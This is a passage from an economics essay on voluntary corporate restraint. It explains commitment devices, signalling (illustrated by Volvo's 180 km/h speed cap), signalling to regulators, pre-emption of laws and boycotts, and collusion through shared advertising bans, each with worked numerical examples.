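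AMD and Intel signed a technology agreement in 1982. An arbitrator later found that Intel had breached parts of it and awarded AMD permanent, royalty-free rights to the Intel technology in AMD's version of the 386. Intel challenged the award, and the case lasted until the Supreme Court of California decided *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (1994), when the 386 was nine years old. A licence may be hard to take back, but enforcing it in court can take most of a product's life.

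A firm can also put up a hostage, something valuable that it will lose if it breaks its word. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, observes that believable promises between trading partners mostly involve specialised, irreversible investments. For example, a factory built to supply a single customer loses much of its value if the customer leaves.

Money can serve as a hostage too. The watchmaker that promised not to sell health data could deposit a sum with a third party and collect the interest for as long as it kept its promise. If customers needed five years to discover a breach, the 10 million a year from selling data would by then have grown to about 61 million, with interest, so a deposit of 61 million would remove the temptation. Customers would have to pay only the 10 million a year that restraint costs the firm, instead of the 16.1 million needed when reputation is the only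 safeguard. Customers who together valued privacy at 15 million could then get it for less than it was worth to them.

This assumes that the firm can spare 61 million and that somebody can judge whether it has broken its promise. Customers would want the money, so they have a reason to say it has. Schelling suggests that two people who don't trust each other may find a third person they both trust to hold the stakes.

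Contracts with penalties can be easier to escape than they look, because the other party can agree to cancel them. In the house sale, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to call off the bet. The third party should accept, since it gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Schelling notes that betting with many people would help the buyer, because the seller would have to find and persuade them all. Choosing a partner who cares about the restraint itself should also help. For example, an environmental group with control over a company's logging is unlikely to sell that control back cheaply.

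A public promise is easier still to reverse, since the firm can usually withdraw it with an announcement. But it has some force where consumer law forbids deception. Even if selling health data is lawful, a watchmaker that promises not to and then does so secretly has misled its customers, and a court or regulator may punish it for that. Schelling mentions that textbooks list being sued among the legal privileges of a corporation. It is a privilege because people will do business more readily with a firm they can sue. The law is less help if the firm openly changes its policy for future customers, because it may then have deceived no one.

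Outside certifiers usually bind a firm least, because it can stop hiring them. They are mainly useful for providing evidence, which can make a big difference when customers cannot check a promise themselves. If an auditor's yearly check cut the watchmaker's detection lag from five years to one, the total premium needed to keep it honest would fall from 16.1 million to 11 million a year, before the auditor's fee.

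### When a commitment backfires

A commitment that nobody sees has a cost but no benefit. Suppose the firm with the everlasting machine destroys its moulds after making the first million, but buyers don't hear about it. They still expect to pay 40 next year, so they pay only 46 now. The firm earns 46 million, when it could have earned 82 million by keeping the moulds. An entrant that secretly limits its capacity has the same problem, since the established firm will fight it as if there were no limit.

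Announcing the commitment may not be enough. Schelling points out that the other side also needs evidence, and that a signed cheque proves more than a telephone call about one. Some kinds of restraint are hard to prove. A firm that says it has deleted its customers' data, for example, has to show that no copies remain.

Two firms may also bind themselves to plans that don't fit together. If the phone maker commits to the new plug while the charger maker commits to the old one, they earn 0 and 1. Either would have done better by giving way. Each firm has a reason to commit first, and rushing to do so makes this outcome more likely.

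Even a visible commitment can become expensive if circumstances change. The entrant that can serve only 10 customers earns 800 by charging them 80 each, again ignoring costs. If the established firm closes before the year begins, the entrant can charge those customers 100 each and earn 1,000. With a one-in-ten chance of closure, its expected income is 820. Without the cap, it could serve everyone, and would earn nothing if the established firm stayed but 10,000 if it closed, or 1,000 on average. The cap pays only if the chance of closure is below about 8%.

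An escape clause or a time limit would reduce this risk but make the commitment less convincing. If the machine maker could bind itself to stay out of the second group's market for only five years, the first group would pay about 64.6 for a machine now. The firm would earn 88.2 million in today's money, which is 6.2 million more than with no promise, compared with a gain of 18 million from a permanent promise.

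Schelling suggests that people who do not yet trust each other divide a large bargain into small steps. If two people have each agreed to give a million dollars to charity on condition that the other does too, they can take turns giving small amounts, so that neither risks more than one instalment. Two firms could give up a practice in the same way, one product or region at a time, and stop if the other did not follow. This works only for a restraint that they can divide, which rules out steps such as removing a speed limiter or publishing a secret.

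## Restraint as a signal of what kind of firm it is

According to the signalling explanation, a firm gives up something visible so that others will draw conclusions about something they can't see. For example, a car buyer can easily find out that a car has no high-speed driving mode, but not how carefully its maker tested the brakes. If careful makers are the ones that leave the mode out, the buyer can learn something about the brakes from its absence. The signal can work even if the firm could reverse the restraint and the buyer doesn't want it for its own sake.

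Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when such conclusions are justified. He imagined an employer who cannot tell the more productive applicants, worth 2 to the employer, from the less productive ones, worth 1. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1, in money and effort, and the more productive ones 0.5. For simplicity, Spence assumed that education teaches nothing useful. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive applicants get the education, because it costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1. The less productive ones do without, because it would cost them 1.5 for the same raise. The employer then finds that educated workers are more productive and keeps paying them more.

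The signal works only because it is easier to send for people who have the quality the employer wants. If it were equally hard for everyone, all applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Merely claiming to be careful doesn't work as a signal for a firm, because a careless firm can make the same claim just as easily. Misleading green claims have the same problem.

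For education to signal productivity, it must cost more productive applicants less, but that difference may not be enough. If applicants could buy only one unit of education or three, one unit would cost too little to deter the less productive applicants, while three would cost the more productive ones more than the raise they would get.

### Two carmakers and a feature ban

Suppose one carmaker cares most about safety and another about speed, but buyers don't know which is which. A reputation for safety is worth 8 million a year to either. Dropping the high-speed mode costs the speed-minded maker 12 million but the safety-minded maker only 3 million, because few of its customers want that mode.

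The safety-minded maker gains 5 million by dropping the mode, while the speed-minded maker would lose 4 million by doing the same. Only the safety-minded maker therefore drops the mode, and buyers are right to treat its absence as evidence of safety.

The signal works as long as being believed safe is worth between 3 million and 12 million. Stronger demand for safety can therefore ruin it. If being believed safe were worth 15 million, the speed-minded maker would also drop the mode and gain 3 million.

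Copying can also become cheaper for the speed-minded maker if its customers lose interest in speed. If the cost of copying falls to 6 million, that maker gains 2 million by doing it, so both makers drop the mode and buyers learn nothing from its absence.

This lasts only if safety-minded makers are common enough, because buyers who know that everyone copies will pay only for the chance that a maker is safe. If 80% of makers are safety-minded, each maker gains 6.4 million, which still covers the speed-minded makers' cost of 6 million. Nobody brings the mode back, because buyers would assume that a maker that did cared most about speed. Spence describes the same problem in the job market, where employers may go on demanding a qualification even though they can no longer learn anything from it.

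If only half of makers are safety-minded and all the others copy them, a maker without the mode has a 50% chance of being safety-minded. That chance is worth 4 million, less than the 6 million that copying costs, so the speed-minded makers won't all keep copying. The market can settle with a third of them copying. A maker without the mode is then safety-minded with a probability of 75%, which is worth exactly the 6 million that copying costs. Buyers still learn something from the missing mode but can no longer rely on it.

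A safety-minded maker can restore the signal by giving up more. If a stricter ban cost twice as much, 6 million for the safety-minded maker and 12 million for the other, only the safety-minded one would adopt it. It would keep 2 million of the 8 million, down from the 5 million it kept under the milder ban before copying became cheap, and buyers would know no more than they did then.

Signalling can even leave safety-minded makers worse off than if no signal existed. If 80% of makers were safety-minded and there were no signal, each would receive 6.4 million without giving anything up, compared with 5 million after paying for the original ban. Safety-minded makers gain from the ban only if they make up less than 62.5% of the market. Spence likewise finds that productive workers benefit from signalling only when they are a small enough share of the workforce. Even when signalling hurts them,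 no productive worker can safely stop alone, because the employer would assume that worker was less productive.

### Volvo's speed cap

When Volvo Cars announced its 180 km/h speed cap in March 2019, it called the cap "a strong signal about the dangers of speeding", meaning a message to drivers. The cap would be a signal in Spence's sense if buyers could learn something about Volvo from it.

Volvo Cars aimed for nobody to be killed or seriously injured in a new Volvo by 2020. Its chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, told Reuters that the company was unlikely to meet that goal without changing how people drive. Frost (2019) reports in *Volvo to limit car speeds in bid for zero deaths* that Samuelsson conceded the speed cap might put off a few buyers in countries such as Germany, where drivers routinely reach 200 km/h on unrestricted motorways, but expected it to attract new ones. When the company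 applied the cap to every new car in May 2020, it said it had an obligation to lead on the issue "even if this means losing potential customers".

Some customers threatened to cancel their orders, according to Motor1's *Tuners Have Already Fiddled With Volvo's 112-MPH Top Speed Limiter*. Buyers of the fastest models lost the most speed, as one of those models had previously reached 250 km/h. Volvo Car Germany's press release *Absicherung auf 180 km/h Höchstgeschwindigkeit* (2020) said that nobody could unlock the cap after delivery and that only special vehicles such as police cars would leave the factory without it. But Heico Sportiv, a German firm that modifies Volvos, raised the limit by 30 to 70 km/h with its tuning software.

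Such modifications weaken the signal. If drivers can cheaply restore the lost speed, a speed-minded maker loses fewer customers by copying a safety-minded maker's cap.

The cap was still in place in 2026. Preliminary specifications from Volvo Cars (2026) for the EX60, an electric SUV launched that January, list a top speed of 180 km/h for all three versions. ArenaEV's *Volvo EX60 2026* lists the same top speed for the most powerful version, which has 680 horsepower.

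Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the cap's effect on Volvo's sales. Volvo sold roughly 710,000 cars in 2025, according to Volvo Cars' *Sustainability Update 2026*, about the same as the 705,452 it sold in 2019, the last full year before the cap. An effect would be more likely to show in the German figures, but too much else changed to isolate it. Volvo Car Germany's *Volvo im Jahr 2020 besser als der Gesamtmarkt* (2021) reports that registrations there fell from 53,357 in 2019 to 47,194 in 2020, but that was the first year of the pandemic, and Volvo's market share rose. Volvo Car Germany's *Mehr als 62.000 Neuzulassungen* (2025) credits the record 62,326 registrations in 2024 mainly to plug-in models.

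### A strong signal or a cheap one

Most Volvo buyers probably lost little from the 180 km/h cap. Hardly any country besides Germany has roads where they could legally drive that fast, and Germany accounted for about 8% of Volvo's sales in 2019. Carsales' *All Volvo cars now limited to 180km/h* reports a belief that Volvo considered a lower cap but chose 180 as the best balance between safety and buyers' attitudes.

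Even in Germany, the cap seems to make little difference to journey times. In July 2020, twelve journalists drove capped and uncapped versions of the same Volvo over a 458 km route, almost all of it on motorways. On a drive of nearly four hours, the uncapped cars, which could reach 220 km/h, finished only four minutes sooner on average and used about five litres more diesel. Volvo Car Germany admitted that the test was not representative, and the company had an obvious interest in showing that drivers would not miss the speed. The test also took place on weekdays between about 9 a.m. and 2 p.m., so it is weak evidence about journey times on an empty motorway at night. Some buyers also like owning a fast car even if they rarely drive it fast.

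The strength of Volvo's signal depends on how much the cap would cost a less careful maker that wanted to look like Volvo, so a low cost to Volvo does not by itself make the signal weak. In the example of the two carmakers, the ban is a good signal partly because it costs the safety-minded maker little.

A speed cap like Volvo's would presumably be costly for a sports-car maker, even though German carmakers already observe an informal limit of 250 km/h. But few buyers need help telling a sports-car maker from Volvo. They are more likely to compare Volvo with other makers of family cars, whose customers wouldn't much miss the extra speed either. Those makers could adopt the same cap cheaply, whether or not they took as much care over safety.

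The spread of electric cars should make copying cheaper still. Kane (2020) explains in *Volvo Limits Speed To 180 Km/h* that most electric cars have a single gear, so a high top speed means slower initial acceleration unless the maker fits a much bigger motor. Most mainstream electric models therefore already had modest top speeds. A maker that switches to such cars gives up little by capping their speed, much like the speed-minded maker whose cost falls from 12 to 6 million.

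Volvo also had less to prove than an unknown firm would, because it had been known for safety since it introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959. Signalling pays best for firms that buyers are unsure about. Suppose buyers are already 90% sure that a maker is safety-minded, and wouldn't think less of it for not having a cap. If full confidence is worth 8 million a year, removing the remaining doubt is worth only 0.8 million, which doesn't cover even a cost of 3 million.

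The cap therefore looks like a signal that required fairly little sacrifice from Volvo, and buyers may have learned little from it that they did not already believe. Volvo could still have gained from the publicity. Carsales described the cap as the main topic of conversation at the Geneva motor show, where other carmakers were presenting new models. The company's managers may also simply have wanted to save lives.

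### Showing a regulator that a stricter law is affordable

A regulator may want to ban a harmful practice but not know how much a ban would cost. Firms know more, but they usually have a reason to exaggerate. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) shows how a firm might restrain itself before the law requires it, to demonstrate that the cost is low. The firm wants the law because it will hurt its rival more than itself.

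Suppose two paint makers each earn 100 million a year using a polluting solvent. A cleaner one costs more, but one of the firms has a patented process that makes the change easier. Both firms know whether the clean solvent is cheap or expensive to use, and the government does not. The patent holder's yearly profits, in millions, are:

| | Clean solvent is cheap | Clean solvent is expensive |
|---|---|---|
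| **Both firms use the old solvent** | 100 | 100 |
| **Only the patent holder switches** | 80 | 50 |
| **A law makes both firms switch** | 130 | 110 |

The patent holder earns more under the law, although its own costs rise, because its rival's costs rise more and it wins some of the rival's customers. This requires a large advantage. In the version of Denicolò's model where firms compete on output, the law must raise the rival's cost per unit by more than twice as much as it raises the efficient firm's.

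The government wants to pass the law only if the solvent is cheap, but it cannot rely on the patent holder's word. The firm gains from the law either way, so it would say the solvent is cheap even if it were expensive. Switching early is more convincing because it costs 20 million a year if the solvent is cheap and 50 million if it is expensive.

Suppose the patent holder can switch this year, and a law passed in response would start next year and last five years. At 10% interest, the law is worth about 114 million to the firm today if the solvent is cheap, so it makes sense to spend 20 million on switching early to bring the law about. If the solvent is expensive, the law is worth only 38 million, and the firm won't spend 50 million on switching early. The government can tell from an early switch that the solvent is cheap, so it passes the law.

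A longer-lasting law makes the signal less reliable. If the law lasts eight years or more, it is worth over 50 million to the firm even when the solvent is expensive, so the firm is tempted to switch early then too. If the government always responded to an early switch with a law, it would sometimes impose one that costs more than it is worth.

Denicolò finds that the most likely outcome is then a mixture. Suppose the law would be permanent, the government initially sees a one-in-four chance that the solvent is cheap, and it wants the law only if that chance is at least one-half. The patent holder always switches early if the solvent is cheap, and does so a third of the time if it is expensive. After an early switch, the two cases are equally likely, so the government is undecided and passes the law half the time. Overall, the government has a one-in-eight chance of passing a law it would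 regret if it knew the cost, and the same chance of failing to pass a worthwhile one. The government could also ignore early switching altogether, in which case no firm would switch early, but Denicolò considers this less plausible.

A stricter law can also keep out a new competitor. In another version of the model, a second firm will enter the market unless the law requires the more expensive clean technology, which would prevent it from recovering the cost of entering. The established firm may prefer the higher cost to the competition. If the clean technology raises its unit cost from zero to a quarter of the highest price any customer would pay, it still earns about 27% more as the only seller than it would by sharing the market without that added cost.

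### How this differs from pre-emption

A firm that restrains itself to pre-empt regulation hopes the government never acts, whereas Denicolò's efficient firm wants a stricter law and would be disappointed if its restraint satisfied everyone without one. Pre-emption can benefit a whole industry, but this kind of signalling to a regulator depends on a conflict between firms, because the efficient firm profits at its rivals' expense.

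It also differs from signalling to customers, because only the government has to notice the restraint. Denicolò suggests this could explain restraint that shoppers rarely see, such as cleaner factory processes or cleaner materials sold to other manufacturers.

The order of events alone doesn't distinguish the two motives. Denicolò notes that governments often tighten the rules after some firms have gone beyond them. But those firms may have failed to prevent the law, succeeded in making it milder, or seen it coming and prepared early. The motive is clearer if the firm campaigned for the stricter law while its rivals opposed it, and then gained market share.

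California's petrol rules come close to this pattern. Arco, an oil company, developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked the state's air regulator to base its new standard on it. The regulator adopted the rules in 1992, despite strong opposition from the industry association. Denicolò cites research by the economist Jennifer Brown that found the industry became more concentrated afterwards, so Arco may well have gained. But the regulator could have learned from Arco's technical data that the fuel was affordable, without any costly restraint.

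In the mid-1980s, DuPont broke with other makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and lobbied for tighter limits on their use. It held patents on substitutes and gained considerable market power once the limits took effect. This is good evidence that a firm can profit from a law that raises its rivals' costs, but weaker evidence of signalling, since DuPont could have lobbied for the law without first giving up any sales.

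Volvo's cap could in principle serve the same purpose, since a law limiting all cars to 180 km/h would cost Volvo almost nothing and hurt makers of faster cars. Volvo said it wanted to start a discussion about whether carmakers have a right, or even an obligation, to change how people drive, but its announcements of the cap did not call for such a law.

Restraint can also persuade a regulator to impose a rule the firm hoped to avoid. If the patent holder had no advantage over its rival and switched to the clean solvent early only to prevent a law, the government could still conclude that the solvent was affordable and require everyone to use it.

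## The pre-emption explanation: restraint heads off laws and boycotts

Firms often restrain themselves in the hope of avoiding new laws. In March 1995, six of Wall Street's biggest securities firms agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives trading. The Wall Street Journal described the agreement as an effort to head off legal restrictions. Maxwell and colleagues quote that report and an official of the American appliance makers' association, who thought an industry could avoid regulation only by moving "faster than the government".

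Citizens may settle for such restraint because getting a law passed takes money and effort. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, citizens compare the restraint with what they would gain from a law, minus the money and effort needed to pass it, so firms can often satisfy them with less than the law would require.

### Restraint, then politics, then competition

The model has three stages. First, firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and cannot reverse that choice. Next, citizens see what the firms have done and decide whether to fight for a law. If they fight, they pay the organising costs, and then both sides spend money on lobbying, which determines how much more the firms must cut. Finally, the firms compete in the market, bearing the cost of both the voluntary and the required cuts.

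The restraint has to be binding, or the firms could start polluting again once the citizens' campaign dissolved. Maxwell and colleagues assume the firms can organise at no cost, because there are few of them and each can easily work out what a law would cost it.

Suppose five paper mills pollute a river. Together they could cut their pollution by up to ten units, at 10 million per unit. The first unit cut is worth 19 million to people downstream, the second 17 million, and so on down to 1 million for the tenth. If citizens fight, they win a law that requires half of the remaining cuts, and the mills spend 15 million on lobbying.

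If the mills have cut nothing, the law requires them to cut five units. That is worth 75 million to citizens and costs the mills 65 million, including the lobbying. But if the mills have already cut four units, a law adds only three more, worth 11, 9 and 7 million, or 27 million in total. Citizens then have no reason to fight for the law if doing so would cost them that much or more. The table shows how much the mills must cut to prevent a fight, depending on what it would cost citizens to organise and lobby. Amounts are in millions.

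| Cost of a fight to citizens | Voluntary cut that just prevents it | Cost of that cut to the mills | Do the mills make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | None | 0 | No need |
| 48 | 2 units | 20 | Yes |
| 27 | 4 units | 40 | Yes |
| 12 | 6 units | 60 | Yes |
| 3 | 8 units | 80 | No, the law costs only 65 |

When a political fight would cost citizens 75 million or more, they stay out of politics even if the mills do nothing, so restraint would waste money. As that cost falls, the mills have to cut more to keep citizens out. At 12 million, the mills cut six units, which is more than the law would have required, because doing so saves the 15 million they would have spent on lobbying. Below about 9 million, restraint is too expensive, so the mills make no voluntary cuts and fight the law instead.

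The mills can't always prevent a fight by offering the five units that a law would have required. Citizens would keep those five units and could still campaign for a law that brings the total to seven and a half. Restraint can therefore be a bad choice for the mills when it is easy for citizens to campaign.

Voluntary cuts that are too small to prevent a fight leave the mills worse off than no voluntary cuts. If a fight costs citizens 12 million and the mills cut only two units, citizens fight anyway and the law brings the total cut to six units. The mills then pay 75 million, including lobbying, instead of the 65 million they would have paid without voluntary cuts.

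Maxwell and colleagues point out that pre-emption can work even if getting organised costs citizens nothing. Lobbying is still expensive, so citizens may accept the firms' restraint instead.

A reform that makes political action easier for citizens can therefore lead to more restraint or less. From 1987, for example, American manufacturers had to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, which made it much easier for citizens to find out what a nearby factory was emitting. In states where political action had been too difficult for citizens, the model predicts that some firms would begin to restrain themselves. Where environmental groups were already very strong, firms might decide that regulation was inevitable and stop restraining themselves.

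### Why restraint weakens one side and hardens the other

Voluntary cuts make citizens less willing to fight for more because the first cuts bring the most valuable improvements. The mills' first four units of cuts are worth 64 million to the people downstream, and the last four only 16 million. Firms usually make the cheapest cuts first, so they lobby harder against further cuts, which cost more. Maxwell and colleagues say that restraint makes consumers "soft" and firms "tough".

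The second effect isn't visible in the paper mills' costs because every unit costs them the same. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) combines both effects in one formula. A regulator spends money to get a law passed, a firm spends money to stop it, and the chance that the law passes equals the regulator's share of their total spending. If V is what the law would still be worth to the regulator and C is what it would still cost the firm, that chance is V/(V + C).

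Suppose the law would require all ten units, and that the first costs the firm 1 million, the second 3 million, and so on up to 19 million for the tenth. The regulator values each unit as much as the citizens did. With no restraint, V and C are both 100 million, so the law has a 50% chance of passing. After five voluntary units, V is 25 million and C is 75 million, so the chance falls to 25%, and after eight units it falls to 10%.

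Each side also adjusts its lobbying to how much the other spends. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, firms lobby less when citizens lobby less, which works against the stronger incentive to lobby that firms have after restraining themselves. Restraint still leads citizens to spend less and firms to spend more, as long as one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works.

This differs from Kreps and Wilson's model, in which a monopolist deters rivals by making entry into its market unattractive. The mills' restraint makes fighting more attractive to citizens, but it increases the appeal of staying at home even more. If a fight costs 27 million, four voluntary units raise the value of fighting from 48 to 64 million and the value of staying at home from zero to 64 million.

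### When only a pact is enough

Each mill would prefer that the others make the cuts, but it knows that citizens will fight if the total cut is too small. Whether this is enough to keep a mill from holding back depends on how much each one must give up.

When a fight costs citizens 27 million, the mills need to cut four units of pollution to prevent one, so each pays 8 million. If one mill refuses, the others will have cut only 3.2 units, and citizens will fight. The law then requires all five mills to cut half of the remaining 6.8 units, or 3.4 units, in equal shares. The mill that refused pays 6.8 million for its share and 3 million for lobbying, or 9.8 million in all. It does better by cutting voluntarily, even without a pact.

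When a fight costs only 12 million, each mill must pay 12 million to prevent it. A mill that refuses will pay only 8.2 million (5.2 million under the law and 3 million for lobbying), because the other four have already cut 4.8 units and the law builds on those cuts. It therefore refuses, and since the others expect this, voluntary restraint by separate firms fails. A pact that bound all five could still succeed, since each would pay 12 million instead of the 13 million it pays if no mill restrains itself and the law passes.

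Maxwell and colleagues prove this more generally. Firms acting separately can pre-empt a law when organising costs are high and a little restraint is enough, but at some lower costs only a pact can. American antitrust law seems to allow such pacts, as far as they know, because it forbids firms to collude on prices and output but not on pollution control.

Free-riding gets worse as the number of firms grows, but the number of firms also affects how hard each side would lobby and how strict the law would be. The firms may then need either more or less restraint to prevent a fight, so one cannot tell from the model whether pre-emption is more likely in industries with few firms or many.

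### Five firms and an uncertain law

The people downstream were certain to get their law if they fought for it, but firms usually know only that restraint makes a law less likely. Suppose five snack makers advertise to children, and stopping would cost each of them 10 million. A law would cost each firm 40 million in total, including that 10 million, so a firm that had already stopped would lose another 30 million if the law passed. The chance of a law is 50% if no firm stops, 45% if one does, 40% if four do and 10% if all five do.

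The chance of a law falls steeply only when the last firm stops, because children still see advertisements as long as one firm runs them. Fleckinger and Glachant explain that a regulator works harder for a law the more there is to gain from it. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the regulator, and obtaining it with probability p takes 100p² in effort. The regulator does best to aim for a 50% chance. If four firms stop but the fifth carries on, the law might still be worth 80, and the regulator aims for 40%. If all five stop and only 20 is left to gain, the regulator aims for 10%. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials that fit this pattern. Restraint reduced their demand for a law most when every company in the industry took part.

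Each firm compares what it can expect to pay, in millions, if it restrains itself and if it does not:

| What the other four do | Firm restrains itself | Firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| None restrains itself | 10 + 45% of 30 = 23.5 | 50% of 40 = 20 |
| All restrain themselves | 10 + 10% of 30 = 13 | 40% of 40 = 16 |

A firm loses 3.5 million by restraining itself if no other firm does, and saves 3 million if all the others do. There are therefore two stable outcomes: either all five firms restrain themselves or none do. Every firm would prefer the first, which costs each of them 13 million instead of 20 million. A mix can't last, because as long as at least one firm holds out, any firm that restrains itself can expect to pay at least 22 million, and it would pay no more than 20 million if it stopped.

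In the cereal makers' prisoner's dilemma, each firm did better by advertising, no matter what its rival did. By contrast, the last snack maker wants to join the pact once the other four have, so the pact can hold without punishment. But each firm has to be confident that the others will join, and should join only if it sees at least a 54% chance that all four will. Even if it thinks each of them is 85% likely to join, independently of the rest, the chance that all four will is only about 52%, so it does better to stay out.

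The firms can remove this risk by agreeing that the pact takes effect only once all five have signed. A trade association can do something similar by making restraint a condition of membership. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry's association required its members to adopt a safety programme called Responsible Care. A survey by the association had found that Americans trusted chemical firms about as little as tobacco firms. Thomas Lyon, writing in the magazine Regulation (2003), describes the programme as an attempt to win back public trust and forestall government intervention.

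The snack makers' pact depends on how politicians respond to a single holdout. If restraint by four firms reduced the chance of a law to 30%, the fifth could expect to pay 12 million if it stayed out and 13 million if it joined. It would free-ride, and the other four would then be better off abandoning restraint too. Without punishment for holdouts, the pact holds only if the chance of a law stays above 32.5% until the last firm joins.

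### Bargaining and gridlock

In Europe and Japan, regulators often try to negotiate a voluntary agreement with an industry before seeking a law, as the European Commission did with carmakers over carbon dioxide emissions. Fleckinger and Glachant find that when such talks are possible, a firm restrains itself early only if it expects the regulator to bargain hard. Early restraint weakens the regulator's threat in the talks, because the regulator then has less to gain from a law. But it also commits the firm to a cost it would have avoided if the talks and the law both failed. If the regulator is a weak negotiator, the firm does better to wait for a good deal.

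A legislature may also be unable to agree on a law, which limits how much restraint a firm needs. Baron (2014), in *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics*, argues that a firm facing only a political threat will restrain itself just enough to cause this deadlock. Suppose restraint is measured from 0 to 10. The majority in a parliament wants 8, and a president who can veto laws wants 4. If a firm does nothing, the majority can pass a law that requires just under 8, because the president slightly prefers that to 0. But if the firm chooses 4, the president will veto anything stricter and the majority will not vote for anything looser, so no law passes.

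In Baron's model, lobbying is an alternative to restraint, so a firm that does more of one does less of the other. If activists draw the attention of voters in the districts of the legislators whose support matters most, lobbying those legislators becomes more expensive, and the firm restrains itself more instead. Activists who threaten the firm directly can push it further than the legislature would, to 5 or 6 in the example.

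### Boycotts

Activists can succeed without a law by threatening a firm directly. In *Private Politics*, Baron (2003) uses the title phrase for this kind of conflict because the parties do not rely on lawmaking or the courts. Many American activists turned to it after the 1970s wave of social regulation had passed. They mainly use corporate campaigns, which often include a boycott.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how boycotts interact with the law. In the model, a firm can permanently restrain itself at any time, an activist can start a boycott or call it off, and a regulator can impose a rule. A boycott is expensive for both the firm and the activist.

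If no regulator is ready to act, the firm restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott, and private politics helps activists and harms the firm. If a regulator is active, the firm restrains itself to avoid a rule, and private politics instead benefits the firm at the activists' expense.

The difference comes from what would have happened otherwise. If no regulator cares, the watchmaker that earns 10 million a year from selling health data can do so indefinitely. A boycott that would cost it 15 million a year makes it stop, so it loses that income and the activists get what they wanted. But suppose a regulator would otherwise have banned the sales at once. Because imposing a rule has administrative costs, a regulator who thinks the firm may stop by itself has a reason to wait. If the regulator waits two years, the firm earns 20 million that it would have lost under an immediate ban, and the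 activists get their way two years later than under the ban. Egorov and Harstad find that the possibility of self-regulation causes such delays, although it also saves administrative costs.

The best-known successful boycott fits the case in which no regulator is active. In 1995, Shell planned to sink an obsolete oil storage tank, the Brent Spar, in the Atlantic Ocean. Governments supported the plan, so the environmental group Greenpeace appealed to consumers instead. Egorov and Harstad write in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* (LSE USAPP blog, 2018) that sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 40% at one point. They contrast this with the boycott of Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula to mothers, which had little success for more than a decade, until regulators in many countries stepped in.

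Egorov and Harstad attribute the difference to competition. A driver can avoid Shell by stopping at the next petrol station, which sells almost the same product, so activists can easily recruit drivers. Shell has thin margins and cannot be sure of winning those drivers back. Nestlé had a dominant position in food and drink, which made a boycott harder to organise and easier to endure. If this explanation is right, we would expect firms in competitive industries to give in quickly or restrain themselves before a boycott starts, and regulators to settle most disputes in concentrated industries. Egorov and Harstad add that boycotts are generally more common in the United States than in continental Europe, but Americans seldom boycott airlines, where four companies dominate the market.

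The Shell and Nestlé cases are weak evidence for the role of competition because they differ in other ways too. Shell only had to find another way to dispose of one storage tank, while Nestlé would have had to give up an ongoing sales practice. A firm with less to lose by conceding should concede sooner, however many rivals it has.

Counting boycotts also understates their influence, since many firms give in before one begins. Baron (2016), in *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism*, stresses that firms must decide whether to restrain themselves before they know if activists will target them. Suppose activists can afford five campaigns a year in an industry of 100 firms and choose their targets at random. A campaign would cost its target 300 million, so each firm's expected loss is 15 million. If restraint costs 10 million and is enough to satisfy the activists, all 100 firms restrain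 themselves and no campaign takes place.

Activists expect to gain more from a campaign against a firm that is easy to hurt, so the firm must concede more to satisfy them and may decide to risk the campaign instead. A firm that activists can hardly hurt has no reason to restrain itself, unless they can put pressure on it through its suppliers or the shops that sell its products.

Restraint may also fail to end the pressure on a firm, because activists can treat its new behaviour as the starting point and demand more. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) concludes that restraint prevents a campaign only if the activists can credibly promise not to come back, or if it leads them to choose another target. A group that expects to run many campaigns has a reason to keep such promises, because future targets will see no point in giving in if it breaks them.

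If restraint only redirects activists to another firm, rivals may compete to look like the less attractive target. Suppose a campaign would cost one firm 30 million and its rival 20 million. Each keeps adding to its restraint until the cost reaches about 20 million, when the rival decides that a campaign would be cheaper. Baron and Diermeier compare this to an auction in which the winner pays what the runner-up was willing to bid. The activists gain more from this competition than from singling out one firm at the start, which gives the industry a reason to act together.

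## The collusion explanation: shared restraint softens competition

Rivals can profit from restraining themselves together even when no legislator or activist is threatening them. Much of what they spend on competing only moves customers from one firm to another, so they save money if they all stop. Customers may not benefit, because firms that compete less fiercely can often charge more.

Suppose two cigarette makers each have half the market, and advertising only persuades smokers to change brands. A campaign costs 10 million a year, and if both firms run one, the two campaigns cancel out. The yearly profits, in millions, with the firm's own profit first, are:

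| | Rival does not advertise | Rival advertises |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm does not advertise** | 60, 60 | 35, 70 |
| **Firm advertises** | 70, 35 | 50, 50 |

Like the cereal makers, these firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Both advertise and earn 50 each, although each would earn 60 if neither advertised.

As with the cereal makers, a pact can hold if any breach would bring the advertising back permanently. The discount factor must be at least (70 − 60)/(70 − 50) = 0.5, the same threshold as before. At 10% interest, the discount factor is 0.91, and a firm would have to earn more than 160 million in the year of the breach to profit from it. Each firm would also notice the other's television advertising almost immediately. In theory, then, the two firms could stay off television without anyone's help.

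A legal ban is still worth more to them than a pact. Neither firm has to trust the other, because the government punishes any breach, and neither risks prosecution for colluding. A ban also binds firms that never joined the pact, including newcomers that need television to make their brands known. Suppose newcomers would otherwise take 5 million a year from each established firm. The ban is then worth 15 million a year to each, a present value of 150 million, and a third of that comes from keeping newcomers out. *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* reports that Quebec's ban on advertising to children had a similar effect, shifting market share from newer cereals to older, better-known ones.

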